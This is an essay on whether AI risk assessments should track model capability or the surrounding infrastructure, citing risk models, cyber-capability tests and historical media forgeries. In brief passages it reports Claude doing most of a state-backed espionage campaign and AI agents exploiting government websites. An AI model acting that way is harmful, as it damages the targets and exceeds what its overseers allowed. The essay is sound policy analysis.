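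They doubted that developers would do this properly and recommended that outsiders lead the work. They wrote that a company that discovered its model was good at hacking would have "no way to prevent this" and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway, so it would be better off not checking. In 2026 the leading companies did check. Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure and turn them into working attacks. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a limited number of companies. OpenAI likewise published what it had learned about Astra.

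Both companies had the option to give different customers different levels of access, which the 2024 essay overlooked. The concern about incentives still applies to a developer that plans to publish its weights, since it cannot choose who uses them.

### A spacecraft whose parts all worked

The idea that safety is a property of a whole system is older than language models. Aerospace engineers created the field of system safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, as MIT professor Nancy Leveson explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she begins her argument by disputing the assumption that accidents happen because something breaks.

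One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The craft sent no data during its descent, but it probably crashed because its software shut down the engines while it was still in the air. When the lander unfolded its legs, their sensors produced brief false signals, which engineers knew was normal for sensors of this kind. The software followed its specification and took the signals to mean that the craft had landed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Conversely, a system with unreliable parts can be safe if a failure leaves it in a harmless state.

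Leveson writes that safety is "a system property, not a component property". Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies her lessons to AI, arguing that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Engineers, in Dobbe's view, have to analyse hazards end to end, including the system's context of use and the institutions around it.

This tradition gives good support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that assessors must look beyond the model, but less to their view that the safeguards belong elsewhere. The Mars software had no instruction to discard signals that arrived before the craft was near the ground, and adding one would probably have saved the mission. Someone would have had to study the whole system to see the danger, but could then have removed it by changing one part. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from the same field, counts eliminating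 a hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, among the most effective measures. The nearest equivalent for AI might be to leave a dangerous ability out of the model.

NASA's project managers could also direct the teams building the legs, the software and the engines, but no one has that authority over all of the AI companies, mail providers and banks.

### Interventions along the causal chain

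*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise account of where safeguards could go. It divides the path from a new AI capability to its effects on society into five stages and describes what could be done before each one. The table follows the paper's example of a criminal who uses AI to write phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

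| Stage | In the example | What could stop or soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Not building the ability, or making the model harder to trick |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available, including to criminals | Releasing it gradually, or removing customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal writes to the staff | Avoidance: making contact details harder to find, or punishing offenders |
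| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's files | Defence: training staff, flagging suspicious messages, or limiting access to sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the secrets and uses them | Remedy: planting false documents among the real ones |

Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two stages "capability-modifying" and those at the last three "adaptation". Adaptation reduces the harm from a given capability that has already spread to a given extent. They compare capability-modifying measures to cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation to adjusting to a warmer climate.

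They think adaptation will become more important because training costs are falling. The computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time of the paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability will therefore cover more and smaller developers over time, perhaps eventually including individuals, and governments could not supervise them all or reasonably want to.

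This is a serious objection to a capability index with a fixed threshold. A government could avoid it by raising the threshold as the best models improve, and Bernardi and colleagues think such rules may stay workable. But older models do not become harmless when the threshold rises. If a 2026 model could help criminals shut down a power station, equally capable models might be cheap, common and below the threshold by 2029, and the power station would have to rely on its own defences.

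Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controlling capabilities and recommend gradual release partly because it gives society time to adapt. Adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even though those dangers had a simpler cause than most of the harms AI might cause.

### Resilience when capabilities grow fast

Narayanan and Kapoor included adaptation in a broader view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which includes preparing for shocks as well as limiting the damage, and they reject nonproliferation, or restricting powerful AI to a few actors.

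They object to nonproliferation partly on practical grounds, because the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep dangerous models locked away, the defence fails after one theft or one cheaper training method. And if thousands of products run on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

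The expectation of slow change is more reassuring about jobs than about crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, or whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. These tools were free to anyone and became a standard part of defence.

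Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. When computer worms were new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are under-defended today, to be "at real risk" from AI.

Defenders such as hospitals have to go through a slow process that attackers can skip. To install a fix, a hospital needs money, staff and a time when it can switch its systems off. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that many systems go without available fixes for months or years. The inertia that keeps AI from abolishing jobs overnight also keeps hospitals from fixing the vulnerabilities that AI finds.

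Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can provide only a short delay, which governments should use to strengthen defences. They say governments have not already done this because resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can put pressure on a handful of AI companies. They still favour resilience, but an assessor has to work with the defences that exist, because planned ones do not yet protect anybody.

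People who stress resilience can also expect AI to advance quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a statement published in November, announces a research organisation called STABL. Its founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure how close AI has come to automating AI research. They regard training models to behave well as only one part of a broad set of defences, and write that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central".

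Fast progress does strengthen one of their arguments. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and the more such models there are, the less any one developer's caution achieves. But they also think the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right about both, the places slowest to build resilience will need it soonest. That is a good reason to start building it now, but it doesn't justify relaxing controls on models in the meantime.

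### Where the model is the best place to act

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, responded to the original essay within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He agrees with many of the essay's points but considers its claim too broad. He argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it. Choosing the best place takes skill and careful thought, he says, and blanket statements that rule out safeguards either in the model or outside it are unhelpful.

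Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this. They wrote that, "with a few exceptions", safety is not a model property, and that testing and training models are not useless. The dispute is therefore about how many exceptions there are.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of stages that must all happen for harm to occur. They did not write it to settle this dispute, but it implies that halving the chance of any one stage halves the expected harm, if nothing else changes. The chain therefore does not favour late stages over early ones. A late safeguard works even against attackers who use somebody else's model or no AI at all, while an early one protects every target at once, including a hospital that will not install an update this year.

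Narayanan and Kapoor mention the least cost avoider principle, a legal idea that assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For phishing that is usually the mail provider, because it can inspect the attachment and already runs a filter. For sexual images of children it is the developer, who loses nothing of value by blocking them. Responsibility for preventing help with biological weapons is harder to assign, because a developer can refuse a narrow set of dangerous requests and a supplier can screen orders, both at modest cost, and neither is sure to catch everything. Having both do it seems sensible when a single failure could kill millions. O'Keefe's claim is modest, and his argument about where to place safeguards is the stronger one.

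### Agents that can see more

The premise that models lack context dates from when most people typed a question into a chatbot and read the answer. An agent can now work for hours with a user's files, messages and programs. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that extensive access to personal information would help a model judge a user's intentions, but thought it would make people less safe overall. Such access breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs, and creates a new way to steal private data.

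This is a good objection to collecting someone's search history so that a chatbot can decide whether to trust them. It is weaker when the user has already given an agent access to those files to get work done, because using the same information to spot a crime adds little to the existing exposure.

The 2025 essay also argued that only the attacker's own software holds the information about how harmless-looking tasks fit together into an attack. That is less true when an agent does most of the work, because it then has access to most of the evidence. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes an espionage campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against roughly thirty targets. Claude did this work despite having access to most of the evidence that it was part of an attack.

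More context does not solve the problem, because an attacker can choose what the agent finds. An honest user's files are informative because nobody arranged them to persuade the agent. A criminal can set up a folder of documents that make it look as if he is testing his own company's security, and the agent may have no independent way to check. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that the model lacks context the attacker has not selected.

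Other people can supply some of the context a model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same observation as Narayanan and Kapoor, that one answer can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked and why. It proposes giving only users with a legitimate need access to specialised knowledge. A verified identity is harder to fake than a cover story. Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring by the model's host. This is far easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an investigator can review hundreds of queries from one account and may also have evidence from a real attack.

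Identity checks and account monitoring are part of the surrounding infrastructure because they sit outside the model. The company that runs the model can install them, measure how well they work and improve them without waiting for banks or hospitals to act, so the usual objection that developers cannot control the infrastructure does not apply. However, these safeguards are lost when a company publishes the model's weights.

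None of this covers agents that do wrong without a malicious user. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) cites Anthropic's report in October that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. The paper concludes that the technology cannot provide hard guarantees and that society should put guardrails on its use and consequences. This conclusion resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but here the problem is the agent's own conduct, which no information about the user would remove. Limits on what an agent can reach would help, and the organisation running it can usually set them.

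### From placing safeguards to choosing an index

Even if most safeguards belong outside the model, capability may still be the better trigger for an assessment, just as seismic data trigger the first tsunami warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for early warning works in much the same way. Testers measure what a model enables attackers to do, and defenders use the results to decide what to prepare for, so a finding about capability triggers a response outside the model. Bernardi and colleagues likewise begin their cycle of adaptation by identifying and forecasting risks, and the information they want collected includes pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities.

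In this literature, *AI as Normal Technology* comes closest to proposing an infrastructure index. It suggests tracking the offence-defence balance in each field instead of measuring risk solely by offensive capability. Working out that balance still requires knowing what the offence can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) also includes capability, since it describes the risks of AI as emerging from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure.

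Much of the resilience programme needs no trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor sort its measures into four groups and consider three worthwhile however AI develops. These three include technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against known risks. A hospital, for example, should fix its software without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. The fourth group, which includes publishing model weights to promote competition, could backfire if AI became very hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor advise caution with these measures and readiness to change course if AI's trajectory changes, so the decision to reverse them would again depend largely on what AI can do.

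They also agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that judging risks in advance works poorly for AI, because the risks are so hard to establish before people use a system. If so, that counts against an infrastructure index too. Someone would still have to predict how an unreleased model would fare against thousands of organisations' defences, which is no easier than predicting what the model can do.

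The argument from context gives little reason to stop using capability to decide when to look closely at a model, but it gives a strong reason to consider the surrounding infrastructure when deciding how strict the safeguards must be. If most hospitals take months to install an update, a developer whose model finds a new way into their systems should keep that ability from the public for longer than if hospitals took days.

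## The case for assessing capability and setting together

A developer may agree that a model able to break into hospital computers needs stricter safeguards when hospitals are slow to install updates, but it still has to decide how much stricter. Neither the model's test scores nor a survey of hospitals is enough to decide this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that test results "alone cannot express risk", so the developer needs to estimate how much harm this model would do in this setting. Supporters of joint assessment therefore want to index assessments to risk itself, using capability and surroundings as inputs to a single estimate.

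### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe harm may be. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that costs a given sum.

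A risk model connects the two kinds of threshold by setting out the steps from a capability to a harm. In its simplest form, the yearly risk is

R = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that each succeeds and h the harm from each success. If T is the highest acceptable risk, the highest acceptable chance of success is

P* = T ÷ (N × h)

The capability threshold should then be the level of capability that would give attackers this chance of success. Both N and h depend partly on the setting, so the capability threshold does too. If banks halve the loss from each successful fraud, the same risk threshold permits a model that succeeds twice as often. Any company that sets a capability threshold is therefore making an assumption about the setting, even if it doesn't say so.

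In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm and neglected how likely that harm was. That can make capability thresholds too strict if few attackers can get hold of the model or if defences have improved. Risk thresholds also let a regulator use a common unit, such as expected deaths, to set the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds written separately for each field may allow far more danger in one than in the other.

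Despite these advantages, Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to determine decisions. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Under this arrangement, the setting influences how high the capability thresholds are, but whether a model crosses them still depends on its capability.

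### The same model under different release conditions

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to quantify cyber risk in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm attackers would do without AI. They add up the results and multiply the total by a factor for the model's availability. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own servers and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 if the model's weights are downloadable.

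Their main evidence on capability comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 tries and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had completed it. On the central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to bring that added harm below $1 billion, a reference figure taken from Californian law. A model that is unacceptable for public release could therefore be acceptable for a small group of well-vetted customers.

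These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The estimate of cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other dollar figure rises or falls with it. Anterola and colleagues chose the availability factors without measurements to base them on, and left out the help AI gives defenders. Their conclusion about public access is fairly robust, since about $18 billion of added harm would remain even if defensive AI cancelled out all the extra phishing and other common attacks. Their estimate for vetted customers is much closer to the limit, and different assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

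Even so, they propose a capability as the trigger. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step attack more often than chance variation around zero would explain, and they would keep this rule even if the harm figures changed. They did not calculate expected harm for biological weapons. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps someone turn a pathogen into a weapon and spread it.

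### Bayesian networks for cyber threats

Multiplying the factors together can hide how they affect one another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that an assessor can update as evidence arrives.

They start from faults in the companies' own thresholds for cyber capability. The thresholds use words such as "meaningful" without defining them, often lack baselines, and treat a model just below a yes-or-no cut-off as safe. They also complain that many thresholds don't make clear whether they describe the model alone or the model in an environment. A threshold for automated attacks on hardened targets, for example, could mean attacks by a novice using the model or by an expert, who might get much further with it. Meta's threshold defines the target more precisely, as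 a corporate-scale network with up-to-date software and more than one identity check at login.

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node with several possible states. An arrow between two nodes means the state of one changes the probabilities of the other. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing in which both the AI's command of language and the company's email filter affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. The table gives invented numbers for a simplified version.

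| Quality of the message | Email filter | Chance that the employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weak | 40% |
| Expert | Strong | 4% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 1% |

Suppose half of all malicious messages are expert quality and 80 per cent of companies have strong filters. Weighting each row by its probability gives an overall chance of 7 per cent. If a new model raises every message to expert quality, the chance rises to 11.2 per cent. If every company gets a strong filter instead, it falls to 2.5 per cent.

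Investigators can also use the network to infer causes from effects. Once they learn that an employee has opened a malicious message, the probability that the company has a weak filter rises from 20 to about 71 per cent, so they would check the filter first.

In a real network, the probabilities would come from model tests, incident reports and expert opinion. An expert's estimate can count as a number of observations, with more for a more confident expert, so that real data gradually outweigh it. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others that could supply figures for both attack and defence. In it, 54 per cent of people who received AI-written emails tailored to them clicked, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages without a false alarm. A test of offensive capability would have measured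 only the click rates.

Jackson and colleagues present the phishing network as an illustration, and found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Large networks are also hard to fill in, because a node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a table with 1,024 rows. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this limit among the method's weaknesses.

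### An image and the decision it supports

Joint assessment can be done without probabilities. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) assess a synthetic image together with the decision process that receives it. For the image, they consider its realism, the legibility of any text, whether a face stays the same across images, and how easily a user can make and correct new versions. For the decision process, they consider what the recipient is asked to do, how much authority the sender seems to have, how fast the image spreads, and what checks come before anyone acts.

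A fake screenshot of a bank transfer costs a company money if the accounts department accepts it as proof of payment. If staff look up the transaction in the bank's records, a perfect forgery works no better than a crude one. A fake photograph of a disaster does harm when people act on it before anyone has checked where it was taken or contacted a source nearby. Better image generation makes both deceptions more plausible, but different people are responsible for the checks that would stop them.

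How realistic an image looks therefore explains only part of the risk. Wu and colleagues point out that even a visibly flawed image can cause an expensive mistake if the recipient trusts the apparent sender. A flawless invoice used as a design template is harmless until someone presents it as a real bill.

Wu and colleagues decline to combine these factors into a score. Public sources offer no common tests, no measured weights for the factors and no representative figures on how often people encounter such images. The researchers instead match each kind of failure to a control, such as calling a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. This helps a company repair its own payment process, but it does not help a regulator decide whether payment fraud or false disaster pictures deserve more attention, or show a developer how much risk the next improvement in lettering would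 add. Developers do get a list of outputs to guard most closely, including identity cards, corporate notices, medical scans and pictures of real people.

### Two models in two settings

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when capability matters more and when the setting does. Criminals use an AI model to take over business accounts on a messaging platform and send false payment requests to the accounts' contacts. The yearly harm is

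harm = attempts × chance of success × people reached × loss per person

Every case has 1,000 attempts, of which the weaker model succeeds in 2 per cent and the stronger one in 6 per cent. A strict platform blocks a stolen account after it has messaged 100 people, and a lax platform after 5,000. The average loss is only $20 per person reached because most recipients pay nothing.

| | Strict platform (100 people) | Lax platform (5,000 people) |
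|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (2%) | $40,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Stronger model (6%) | $120,000 | $6,000,000 |

On either platform, the stronger model does three times as much harm as the weaker one. But the weaker model on the lax platform does almost 17 times as much harm as the stronger model on the strict platform, so ranking these two cases by capability would be badly wrong.

Now suppose that the weaker model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts and that the lax platform blocks a stolen account after 300 messages.

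| | Strict platform (100 people) | Lax platform (300 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (0.1%) | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Stronger model (6%) | $120,000 | $360,000 |

The stronger model on the strict platform now does 20 times as much harm as the weaker model on the lax one, so ranking them by platform would put them in the wrong order.

Because the factors multiply, the ranking depends most on the factor that varies by the largest ratio across the cases compared, whatever its usual size. In the first table, that factor is the number of people reached, which varies fiftyfold while the chance of success varies threefold. In the second, it is the chance of success, which varies sixtyfold while the number of people reached varies threefold.

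This may explain some of the disagreement about indexes, because people in different positions compare different cases. When a developer decides which of its models to release, the setting is much the same for each, so most of the variation in risk comes from capability. When a regulator compares banks, criminals can use the same models against all of them, so most of the variation comes from differences between the banks. The developer could therefore sensibly index risk to capability, and the regulator to infrastructure.

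In practice, the effects of capability and setting do not always multiply. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) gives measured defect rates for AI agents at three capability levels, in a poor context and in a carefully engineered one.

| Agent | Poor context | Engineered context |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.4% | 52.1% |
| Mid-level | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Strong | 49.0% | 0.8% |

The mid-level agent in the engineered context was far more reliable than the strong agent in the poor one. But the better context only halved the weak agent's defect rate, while it cut the other two agents' rates by a factor of more than 50. These were mistakes in ordinary work, so the figures don't directly measure misuse. They do show that an assessor who applies a setting's average effect to every model can be wrong by a wide margin.

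The calculation also changes when a single success is catastrophic. Somebody who releases a highly contagious pathogen does not need a large audience, because the disease spreads by itself. Whether the release first infects 100 people or 5,000 may hardly affect the final toll, so the number of people reached drops out of the comparison. What remains is the chance that anyone succeeds at all. For n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, it is

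1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 attempts make one 99.4 per cent likely, and allowing 10,000 barely changes that. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the overall chance from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. Limiting attempts by restricting access to a model therefore works well while success is unlikely, but helps much less once a model makes success easy.

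This is a good reason to index risk assessments for biological weapons to capability. The size of the audience no longer matters, but the quality of the surrounding defences still does, because suppliers that screen orders for dangerous genetic material lower p for everyone.

### What risk models cannot yet do

The most obvious difficulty is missing data. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups and on weak points in society. Neither can complete a risk model alone, so modellers use expert judgement to fill the gaps.

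*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how this works. Experts assume that a particular test task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably do. They then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. They answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. A computer draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

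*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It separated the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor was the main cause across them. This counts against any index that tracks only one factor.

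But the nine experts who estimated AI's effect on one of these attacks disagreed widely. They differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Those three quantities also depend heavily on conditions outside the model, so the information that a joint estimate adds to a capability test is its least certain part. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

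Such numbers can also look more precise than they are. According to the workshop report, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model has an even chance of completing each. Multiplying the five chances gives the attack about a 3 per cent chance of success. If one underlying skill decides all five steps, the chance could be close to 50 per cent. Estimating these connections is difficult because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs, and there is rarely enough data on any pair. Participants doubted that more detail would help while there is so little evidence.

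Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, so many of their totals are better read as lower limits. A lower limit can help a hospital choose between two defences, but it cannot show that an AI model's total risk is below a threshold. Most risk models describe risk at a single point in time, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

No one can check the results properly either, because the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened. The workshop report suggests checking single steps, for example with trials that measure how much better novices hack with an AI model. Even the baseline is becoming harder to establish, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that investigators cannot see.

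This uncertainty lets interested parties choose convenient figures. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company bound by a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest involving outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps. Workshop participants added that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Outside experts can be biased too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, and that specialists may be worse at estimating probabilities than practised forecasters.

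Capability tests have the same conflict of interest, as Anthropic showed when it was reluctant to find that its models had crossed costly thresholds. But an outsider with access to a model can repeat a test, which isn't possible with an expert's guess about how many criminals will try an attack next year. This is a strong argument against making a risk estimate the sole trigger for a pause or a ban.

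Comparisons are more trustworthy than totals because some errors cancel out. If the true cost of cybercrime is twice what Anterola and colleagues assumed, every dollar figure in their estimate doubles, but the order of the release conditions stays the same. Jackson and colleagues suggest in the workshop report that risk models with different assumptions could be useful even if their totals differ, provided they rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

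For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues' arrangement looks like the best use of joint assessment at present, as long as companies revisit the thresholds it produces. Workshop participants generally wanted companies to do this in response to new evidence, not only on a fixed schedule. That evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption in the risk model, such as one about how quickly hospitals install software updates. If hospitals installed them more slowly than a company had assumed, the company would have to lower its capability threshold or tighten its safeguards, even though its AI model had not changed.

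## Media history: did the same tools do different harm in different eras?

AI models that write, draw and speak convincingly are only a few years old, so only older media have a long record of how much harm they do under different conditions. If forgers used the same technique in two periods and did far more damage in one, something other than the technique must explain the difference. Supporters of an infrastructure index would expect the explanation to be how the forgeries reached people.

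A proper test would keep the tool and the message fixed, change only the channel, and measure the harm. No two historical cases meet that standard, because politics and audiences change along with the media. Four pairs of cases are similar enough to compare, and two statistical studies of radio come closer to a proper test.

### A technique older than Photoshop

Composite photographs are a good test because the method changed little. In 1857 the photographer George Washington Wilson made group portraits of high society by cutting people out of separate photographs, arranging them into a crowd and photographing the result. Viewers wrote to ask when all these people had met, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future*. Levin Corbin Handy later made a picture that appeared to show General Ulysses S. Grant with his troops by pasting Grant's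 head onto another man's body and placing the figure in front of Confederate prisoners of war.

In the 1870s Eugène Appert sold faked photographs of atrocities in the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871. He photographed the locations, posed actors, pasted real people's heads onto the actors' bodies and painted in smoke and blood. Much of the French public seems to have believed the pictures, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), which calls his method the still-picture version of a face-swapped video. The New York Evening Graphic used a similar method in the 1920s and 1930s to illustrate scandals, often with sexual pictures of women.

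Nobody measured how these pictures affected the people who saw them. Two later composites are better documented because both appeared in American election campaigns and caused public controversy.

### Two candidates and two pasted companions

In 1950 Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland was running for re-election, having just led an inquiry into the loyalty of State Department employees, some of whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of communism. Late in the campaign, supporters of his opponent, John Marshall Butler, gave out a four-page tabloid with a picture, captioned as a composite, of Tydings listening attentively to Earl Browder, a Communist leader. The two men stood too far apart in real photographs from the inquiry, so staff at the Washington Times-Herald joined a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to election returns to a reversed 1950 photograph of Browder, then photographed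 the result. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) describes how the picture was made, based on sworn testimony.

The forgery was easier than the printing and distribution. The newspaper printed 500,000 copies "as a favor" for $1,440, or less than a third of a cent each, when Baltimore printers had quoted $2,000 to $4,000. A contractor rented a truck to collect about 12,000 pounds of paper. Workers delivered 169,000 copies door to door, and another 134,206 were mailed. Some 200,000 ended up at the city dump or as waste paper. The named sponsor was the Young Democrats for Butler, a group of about six people whose chairman first saw the tabloid after its distribution.

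Tydings replied in the press and on the radio on the eve of the election, and lost by 43,111 votes. The senators who investigated condemned the picture but concluded that the tabloid "was not of dominant influence". Voters were also angry about a sales tax, and Republicans were gaining across the country. The investigators let Butler keep his seat and recommended a law against misleading composites in campaigns, including composite voice recordings and films.

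In February 2004 John Kerry was the leading candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. Somebody copied a photograph of him at a 1971 peace rally from a picture agency's website and added a false Associated Press credit and the actress Jane Fonda, whom many veterans hated for visiting North Vietnam during the war. Ken Light, who took the original photograph, blamed Photoshop combined with "the massive, unedited reach of the Internet".

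The fake photo went from a message board to a veterans' mailing list and then into two British national newspapers in less than a week, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Republican dirty tricks used doctored photo of Kerry* (2004). Ted Sampley, a veteran who campaigned against Kerry, suspected a forgery and kept it off his website, but he sent it to six friends. "It's a pyramid," he said. People could pass the photo along this way without printing or physically delivering it.

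The correction also spread online. Within weeks, Light found that a web search for his picture brought up explanations of the hoax before the picture itself. One website, however, claimed that Light's original was the fake and that somebody had edited Fonda out.

The internet made distribution faster and cheaper, but there is little evidence that it made the forgery more harmful. Nobody counted the voters who saw the Kerry picture or changed their minds because of it. His opponents also had a genuine photograph to use. The Los Angeles Times' *Vietnam War-Era Photo Seen as a Bid to Tarnish Kerry* (2004) reported that the Washington Times had just published one from a 1970 rally where both Kerry and Fonda spoke, so a voter who disliked Fonda could connect Kerry to her without the forgery.

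The 1950 tabloid carrying the older fake reached homes in the last days of the campaign, whereas the Kerry picture appeared more than eight months before the general election, which left plenty of time to expose it. The tabloid also surrounded its picture with misleading stories, including one that blamed Tydings's committee for holding up arms for Korea. It may well have done more damage than the Kerry picture despite spreading more slowly, although the Senate investigators could not measure its effect.

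### Martians in New Jersey and Quito

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, a novel about a Martian invasion. The play took the form of news bulletins interrupting an ordinary programme. The next morning, newspapers reported a national panic. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, later estimated that six million people had listened and perhaps 1.2 million of them had been frightened. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* repeats those figures but describes the reports of mass panic as wildly exaggerated.

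Other evidence supports the BBC's view. The Library of Congress (2016) notes that only about 2 per cent of the 5,000 households surveyed by telephone that evening had tuned in, and most of those knew the play was fiction. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters about the broadcast. According to Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*, a review of his book, six came from people who had fled their homes and at least 13 from people who had been ready to. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, estimate that fewer than 50 Americans ran outside, and call that a generous reading.

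Letters to CBS are a poor sample, since people who fled might not have wanted to write about it. But if many people had fled, there would be other evidence. Socolow, in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*, found no deaths, no rise in emergency-room visits and no crowds in the streets, although callers jammed the telephone lines in New York and a few other cities.

Some of the fear spread from person to person. In an interview with Princeton University (2018), Schwartz said the most extreme reactions often came from people who tuned in after a friend, relative or neighbour had told them about the show. Newspapers had reason to fear radio as a competitor, as Poynter points out, and they then spread the story of the panic. Most of the frightened letter writers worried about what the reported panic implied about their country.

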